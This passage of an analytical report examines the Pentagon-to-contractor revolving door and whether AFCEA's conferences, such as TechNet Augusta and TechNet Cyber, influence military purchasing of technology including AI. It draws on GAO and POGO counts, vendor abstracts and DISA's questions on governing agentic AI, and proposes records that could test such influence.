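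Both counts covered only lobbyists, directors and executives, so they would not include a retired colonel who manages a software project for a contractor. Neither percentage therefore shows that nine out of ten former officials become lobbyists. Levine and colleagues started with the retired officials instead, which helps explain why they found that well under 1% were registered lobbyists for the largest contractors.

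The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better data. Its *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched the Pentagon's records of everyone who left between 2014 and 2019 with tax data and contractors' personnel records. It found 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials at 14 large contractors in 2019. Of these, 1,616 had been acquisition officials, such as program managers and contracting officers, and 75 had been generals or admirals.

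Both sides have used that figure. At the hearing, Warren described the 1,700 as people "using their DOD contacts on behalf of the defense industry". GAO had counted only where they worked, so her description goes beyond the evidence. Senator Rick Scott stressed how few they were compared with everyone who had left the military. They made up 1.7% of the 100,660 senior and acquisition officials who left in those years, and about 0.11% of the companies' workforces. Danielle Brian, POGO's director, replied that GAO had looked at only 14 of about 100,000 defense contractors. The small percentages are also weak reassurance, because a company may need only one well-placed former general.

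The GAO figure covers 14 companies, including the big weapons makers, FedEx and two drug wholesalers, but leaves out Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, CACI and Oracle, all of which have supplied AFCEA with directors or chairs. General Dynamics, which owns GDIT, is the main overlap with AFCEA.

Newer counts are narrower. POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) identified at least 36 officials who left the Pentagon for defense firms in 2021, again from limited public information. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of high military spending, studied four-star officers. *Majority of Retired 4-Star Officers Got Jobs in Defense Industry* (2023) reported that 15 of them had become directors of or advisers to small and medium-sized arms contractors, and five had become executives at one of the largest. Responsible Statecraft's headline about the finding, *When 80 percent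 of US generals go to work for arms makers*, refers to generals as a whole, but the study covered only the highest rank. It therefore did not cover AFCEA's last two presidents, who retired with three stars.

The latest count covers Congress and does not include retired officers. Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, traced links between the two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* reports that these links involved 21 former lawmakers and 10 former senior staff members, some of whom went to newer technology companies, including Palantir and the autonomous weapons maker Anduril. The study suggests that companies selling AI to the military recruit insiders much as older contractors do.

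### A retired general as host

Critics think contractors hire former officers mainly for the people they know. Lawrence Wilkerson, a retired Army colonel who had worked for Colin Powell, told the Senate hearing that this was the number one reason. POGO cites a 2010 London School of Economics study in which lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The study is good evidence that contacts have market value, but it covers congressional lobbyists, and a retired officer may have more technical knowledge to sell.

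A second concern is that serving officers may be lenient with companies that could later employ them. According to a 1983 Air Force memo quoted by POGO, if an officer complains of high costs and poor quality, "no nice man will come to see him when he retires". Wilkerson testified that while he was at the State Department, he had visitors shown out because they were about to offer him a job.

Both concerns could apply to AFCEA's presidency, although no critic appears to have made the argument in print. The president is a retired lieutenant general who has worked for a supplier and now leads the body that invites serving officers and sells sponsorship to companies. An Army communications officer may find it harder to refuse an invitation from a former Army chief information officer than one from an events company. The officer can also see that the president's career led from the Army to a contractor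 and then to a well-paid association post. Such influence would not require the president to lobby anyone, and POGO, drawing on a Politico investigation, includes "trade association chiefs" among the people whose influence lobbying registers do not capture.

One AFCEA chapter has openly advertised former officials as useful contacts. In May 2026 AFCEA Dahlgren held a networking event the night before the Navy's weapons center in Dahlgren, Virginia, briefed industry. The GovEvents listing urged companies to "arrive prepared to win" and promised them "Bridge Builders", people with close knowledge of the center's programs, including some of its former employees. These people fill the go-between role that critics describe, though at a local level and probably within the law, and their help is also what a newcomer without contacts would find most useful.

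The main answer to the critics is that contractors hire former officials for their expertise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, told the senators that both sides gain from this hiring because the officials bring skills and improve communication. GAO had made the same point. Senator Ted Budd objected to any suggestion that senior officers are "inherently corrupt", and asked what was wrong with taking a job that uses hard-won knowledge. The Pentagon still holds this view. In June 2026, *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* (Kapper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked Congress to loosen the lobbying limits, partly to keep its access to former officials' expertise.

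Senator Tim Kaine suggested a way to tell expertise from influence. Someone who supervised aircraft maintenance and then helps a contractor design a plane that needs less of it is sharing expertise. The same person in a government relations job is probably selling influence. AFCEA's presidency has elements of both. The president needs technical knowledge to put together a useful program on military networks, but the job is to bring people together, and knowing them is part of the qualification. Crawford had left the military about six years before he became president, so many of his old contacts had probably moved on, but a president who hosts serving officers all year keeps making new ones.

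### Critics name AFCEA's peers

The sharpest criticism of associations concerns AFCEA's peers. *How to Sell a Drone* (Heinz, 2026) reported from AUSA's annual meeting in Washington, which drew more than 45,000 people. It argues that such events, where the weapons industry pays and senior officers attend, help bind the two into a powerful political lobby. Shorrock described INSA as a bridge between contractors and the intelligence agencies, a role for which leading contractors had reorganized it in 2005. The Nation's *US Intelligence Is More Privatized Than Ever Before* went further, calling INSA the representative of an intelligence "ruling class". Some of this may reflect on AFCEA, which runs an annual summit with INSA, but Shorrock's comparison of the two boards favored AFCEA.

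Weiler's *Fear and loathing in Defense IT* covers AFCEA's own field but never mentions AFCEA. It criticizes contractors and the officials who fail to enforce the rules. Weiler accuses some officials of tolerating conflicts of interest because they hope to work for their suppliers, and he blames the revolving door for failed Pentagon computing projects. He runs a council that promotes commercial technology in government, so he has his own position to advance.

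AFCEA may have drawn little criticism because it has done little to attract it, because reporters find missiles more interesting than networks, or because they go to the biggest shows. TechNet Cyber expected about 5,000 people, roughly a ninth of AUSA's crowd, and journalists without a clearance could not have attended TECHINT.

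## Do these forums shape what the military buys, including AI?

Defenders and critics of defense associations agree that companies meet officials at the associations' events, but disagree about the effects. A forum's "influence" may mean that companies get a hearing, that officials start to see a problem differently, that a requirement changes, or that a contract goes to a different firm. A conference program can prove that a company got a hearing. A researcher would need drafts from before and after the event to show that the hearing changed a requirement, and a good idea of who would otherwise have won a contract to show that it changed the winner.

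TechNet Augusta, AFCEA's August conference on Army cyber operations, is the best test of these claims because AFCEA has published both the Army's questions and the companies' answers.

### The Army's questions and the sellers' answers

Before the 2025 conference, the Army Cyber Center of Excellence, which trains the Army's cyber and signal soldiers, issued problem statements. Companies replied with short abstracts, and those with the "top solutions" were to present them on a stage called the Engagement Theater. AFCEA's *TechNet 2025 Solutions Showcase* (2025) contains 11 problem statements and 51 abstracts from 35 organizations, all but one of them companies. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, submitted five, and the contractor Peraton submitted four.

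Some of the statements described a narrow need, such as a device that stands in for an enemy radio and shows the damage from a cyber attack. Others were open-ended questions, such as what technology the Army had not yet tried might be a "game-changer" for voice and data communications. Another question was about companies' own difficulties: "What challenges are you (the vendor) facing while integrating AI with your technologies". Its suggested answers were data, computing power, security, trust and cost.

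AI came up more often in the abstracts than in the statements they answered. Four of the eleven statements mention AI or machine learning, but 39 of the 51 abstracts do, and about 34 either offer an AI product or are mainly about AI. Part of the gap is natural, because a statement about predicting events from sensor data invites an answer that uses machine learning. But some companies offered AI for jobs that ordinary software might do. One statement described a need to combine data from many sources and show it on an interactive display. ServiceNow proposed its "AI platform" for this kind of work, while Red Hat, which sells open-source software, proposed data connectors and dashboards without mentioning AI.

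An official who heard only from ServiceNow might conclude that the Army needed AI for this, while one who read both abstracts would know that it had a choice. A forum could change how officials see a problem in either way, but the showcase contains no reactions from officials, so it is not evidence that either happened.

The answers about obstacles to AI are informative, but most promote a product. A ServiceNow specialist listed limited infrastructure, weak security and poor integration with other software, and presented the company's platform as the solution. GuidePoint Security, writing about an automation product called Tines, named the difficulty of using AI on classified networks and the risk of relying on models of uncertain origin. These problems are real, but a seller has little reason to mention ones its product does not solve. SealingTech, which makes equipment for military cyber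 teams, gave more useful detail, which an Army engineer could learn from without buying anything. It found that chips able to run its AI system cost too much for teams deployed far forward, and by testing different models it reduced the memory the system needed to a third.

Officials also needed to check the companies' figures for themselves. AFCEA printed a claim by RapidFort, a software security company, that attackers exploit a vulnerability in 72 days, that companies fix it in 45, and that this gap accounts for 84% of breaches. On those numbers, companies would fix the vulnerability before anyone exploited it, so the two figures may have been swapped by accident.

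Twelve of the 44 authors mention earlier military or government service in their biographies, and two more may have served. Most of the twelve appear to have useful technical or operational experience, including two retired Army warrant officers who had worked on military networks. Raj Iyer best fits the critics' concern. Like AFCEA's last two presidents, he is a former Army chief information officer. He now runs Tsecond.ai, and his abstract offered the Army hardware for running AI without a network connection.

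This case fits both views of such forums. The Army set the questions and AFCEA published the answers, so any competitor or critic can read them, unlike a pitch in a private sales meeting. Yet sellers supplied nearly all the answers. The only abstract from outside industry came from the government's Savannah River National Laboratory. It offered no product and warned that enemies can track soldiers through their phones and other wireless devices.

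### Who got on stage

AFCEA's published material does not make clear who chose the top solutions in 2025 or whether presenters paid. In earlier years, AFCEA chose them. In 2018 its Technical Committee judged more than 40 submissions on criteria that included innovation, potential effectiveness and maturity, according to AFCEA. The next year AFCEA received nearly 80 submissions and applied the same criteria, though AFCEA (2019) does not mention the committee. Coconote's *Insights from TechNet Augusta Conference*, a machine transcript of the 2024 conference, puts that year's total at more than 35 submissions, of which 17 were chosen for presentation. That is almost half, which suggests that selection was not a demanding test of quality.

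AFCEA's guidance for speakers mentions no fee for submitting an abstract. AFCEA asks for "vendor-neutral" abstracts and warns that it will usually reject product pitches. Many of the 2025 abstracts are still product pitches. Armis, a cyber security company, described itself as "the industry leader", and Peraton called its threat-hunting product a "game-changer". AFCEA may have applied the rule only to the talks and published the other submissions without screening them.

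The Army chooses the questions, but if AFCEA still makes the selection, an association that depends on suppliers' money decides which answers the audience hears. Publishing all the abstracts reduces this problem, but only if officials read them. AFCEA's *TechNet 2020 Solutions Showcase* (2020) says AFCEA made that year's collection of more than 60 abstracts available to Army leaders, program managers and technologists.

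A presentation also gave companies a fairly small opportunity. AFCEA's show guide (2024) gives each solution 20 minutes. One talk, on cyberspace operations, began at the same time as an acquisition session in another room, which officials who buy technology may well have attended instead. Still, people with a say in purchases do come to Augusta. A handout AFCEA published for a 2026 session includes biographies of Army Cyber Command's head of capability development and a product manager for defensive cyber systems. Companies clearly get to make their case at the conference, but the program does not show who attended their talks.

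### Looking for a changed requirement

The problem statements changed from year to year. In 2018 the Army said it required AI to support the planning, execution and training of cyberspace operations. In 2019 it asked for "advanced analytics utilizing/including artificial intelligence" for the same kinds of work, which put less emphasis on AI. The 2018 submissions may have persuaded the Army to broaden the wording, or the Army may have had its own reasons. The change is also only indirect evidence about requirements, because a problem statement does not bind any later purchase.

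The older statements do show that the Army was asking for AI seven years before sellers pitched it at Augusta in 2025. Those pitches therefore cannot have created the Army's interest in AI, although they may have affected which uses seemed practical.

Some of the 2020 statements read almost like specifications. The Army wanted a long-distance communications link with a capacity of about one gigabit per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds and a range of at least 800 kilometers. A company answering the statement could only try to meet those numbers. If satellite companies helped set them, they did so before the statement came out, in conversations that AFCEA's published material does not record.

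The Cyber Center of Excellence has also had its own way of turning industry's ideas into requirements. *Cyber Blitz, Cyber Quest drive toward stronger tactical cyber electromagnetic operations* (Kushiyama, 2016) described an experiment called Cyber Quest, in which the center tried out prototypes, drew on new commercial technology and collected requirements. Soldiers who have used a device can say much more about what the Army should ask for than people who have only heard a 20-minute talk. If an idea from Augusta changed a requirement, it may have gone through an experiment like this first.

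The Army also gives companies information at the conference. In the opening keynote in August 2026, Joseph Welch, the Army official in charge of buying command-and-control systems, announced that the Army would extend its new system to I Corps later that year, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). The program was already well under way, so the audience was learning about a decision the Army had already made. Industry speakers there stressed the importance of knowing what troops need, according to AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026). Here the military shapes what companies offer, which is the benefit defenders of forums usually claim.

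### Looking for a changed contract

It is unclear whether any of the 51 abstracts from 2025 led to a contract. The showcase came with no promise of a purchase. AFCEA invites exhibitors at its Baltimore conference to "unlock lucrative sales prospects" but cites no sales from earlier years.

Companies that wanted a contract had a more direct route through the Army, with steps that AFCEA's showcase did not offer. In the same month as the conference, the Army had an open call for technology that could lead to payment, according to a notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2025). The Army evaluated the submissions and could add promising ones to a portfolio run by Army Futures Command. Army units could then choose products from the portfolio for field experiments, pilot tests or limited deployment. The Army could pay through ordinary contracts, more flexible agreements known as "other transactions", or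 a government purchase card.

Even if a presenter later won a contract, the talk might have had nothing to do with it, because several of the companies were already established suppliers. ServiceNow wrote that the Army was using two of its asset-management products at scale. Lumen, a telecommunications company, wrote that it owned and operated about 95% of the backbone network of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks. Onebrief's planning software had recently been used in a large Pacific exercise. Satisfied users inside the military are more likely than an abstract to lead to the next sale for companies like these.

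### Asking AI companies how to oversee AI

Critics of military AI are concerned about who sets the rules as well as who wins the contracts. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), argues that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. It adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems, and it questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check products that companies treat as proprietary. The report's argument concerns technology firms, above all Palantir and Anduril, not associations such as AFCEA.

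One AFCEA event comes close to what they describe. No collection of abstracts for Augusta in 2026 appears to be public, but AFCEA's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026) covers its June conference in Baltimore. DISA contributed a statement saying it was exploring "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, to defend networks. It asked companies hoping to sell it such products how they limit what an AI agent can access, and "what frameworks exist for governing autonomous actions in high-stakes operational environments".

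There is a good defense of this. Companies were already running AI agents, and DISA said openly that the industry lacked mature standards and that it risked deploying insecure or unreliable agents. DISA would hardly have written that if it had been taken in by sales talk. It could also ask companies for their views without adopting them.

The answers show why DISA would need other sources too. ECS Federal, a contractor, described putting AI agents into its own security operations center, where each analyst had been facing more than 2,500 alerts a month. It reported that the agents closed 70% of routine alerts "safely" without an analyst. The abstract does not give the number of closed alerts that were real attacks, which is the figure that matters most for oversight. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies offered a talk called "Intersection of Quantum, AI and Security", the same title it had submitted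 to the Army in Augusta ten months earlier, which suggests that at least some companies reuse talks they already have, whatever the agency asks.

DISA's ability to judge such answers depends on the expertise available inside the government. GAO reported in October 2026 that only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office were filled in February. This may make officials more dependent on vendors, since an official with a difficult question about AI agents has fewer independent colleagues to ask. But the Pentagon also has engineers in its laboratories, in the armed services and at DISA, and the staffing figure does not show where officials went for advice. The vacancies are stronger evidence of weak internal checks than of influence by companies, and they are not evidence about AFCEA.

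### AFCEA beside the larger channels

Companies have more powerful ways to influence military AI than a conference. The most important is holding a contract, because a company that already runs a system works with its users every day and knows what they will want next. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2025 for data and AI tools. They also report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget, on the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets.

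The anthropologist Roberto González described the same shift toward technology firms in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project. He put the combined ceilings of the largest military and intelligence contracts with these firms at at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The Army's 2018 headset contract with Microsoft had a ceiling of $22 billion, but Toh and Ayoub note that it produced no effective prototype and that the Army later reassigned it to Anduril.

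Several large contractors also have people in AFCEA's leadership. Oracle employee Tamara Greenspan, for example, became AFCEA's chair in 2024. Her post cannot have helped Oracle win its share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, because Oracle and three other companies won that contract in 2022.

Companies can also lobby Congress, which decides how much money a program gets, while AFCEA appears to do almost no lobbying. Advisory commissions give executives a formal role in writing recommendations. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress wrote some of the commission's proposals into law. The Pentagon also sends selected officers to work at companies for most of a year, which gives them far more time to absorb a company's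 way of thinking than a few days at a conference in Augusta.

AFCEA probably matters most to companies that lack these channels. Palantir does not need a 20-minute slot to reach the Army, but a small software company might. An introduction at a conference could lead to a trial of its software. This suggests that AFCEA affects which lesser-known suppliers officials have heard of more than it affects whether the military adopts AI.

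### Records that would test the claims

| Claim | Useful records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies get a hearing | Attendance lists for talks, schedules of private meetings | AFCEA and the companies hold most of them |
| Officials see a problem differently | Officials' notes and trip reports, interviews before and after an event | People may not know what changed their minds |
| A requirement changes | Dated drafts, comments on them, market research files | Some drafts are classified or sensitive |
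| A contract goes to a different firm | Award data for sponsors and similar non-sponsors, evaluation files | Companies that sponsor events may also sell harder in other ways |

The drafts would be the most valuable of these. If a new feature appeared in a requirement soon after an event, and only one presenter offered it, an investigator would have a strong lead. The market research file might show whether officials got the idea from the talk, another supplier or their own engineers. If a draft from before the event already contained the feature, the talk could not have been its source.

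To study the effect on contracts, researchers could start with public information and compare companies that all applied to present at an AFCEA event. Comparing sponsors with other companies would be misleading, because firms that spend heavily on sponsorship probably also have larger sales teams. The 2020 showcase marks which submissions AFCEA had selected for presentation by December 18 of that year. Researchers could match selected and unselected companies by size and earlier Army sales, then follow their Army contracts from 2021 on. If the selected companies won no more Army business than the others, presenting probably helped little. If they won more, the judges may have simply picked better products. With only about 60 submissions, one or two large contracts could also decide the result.
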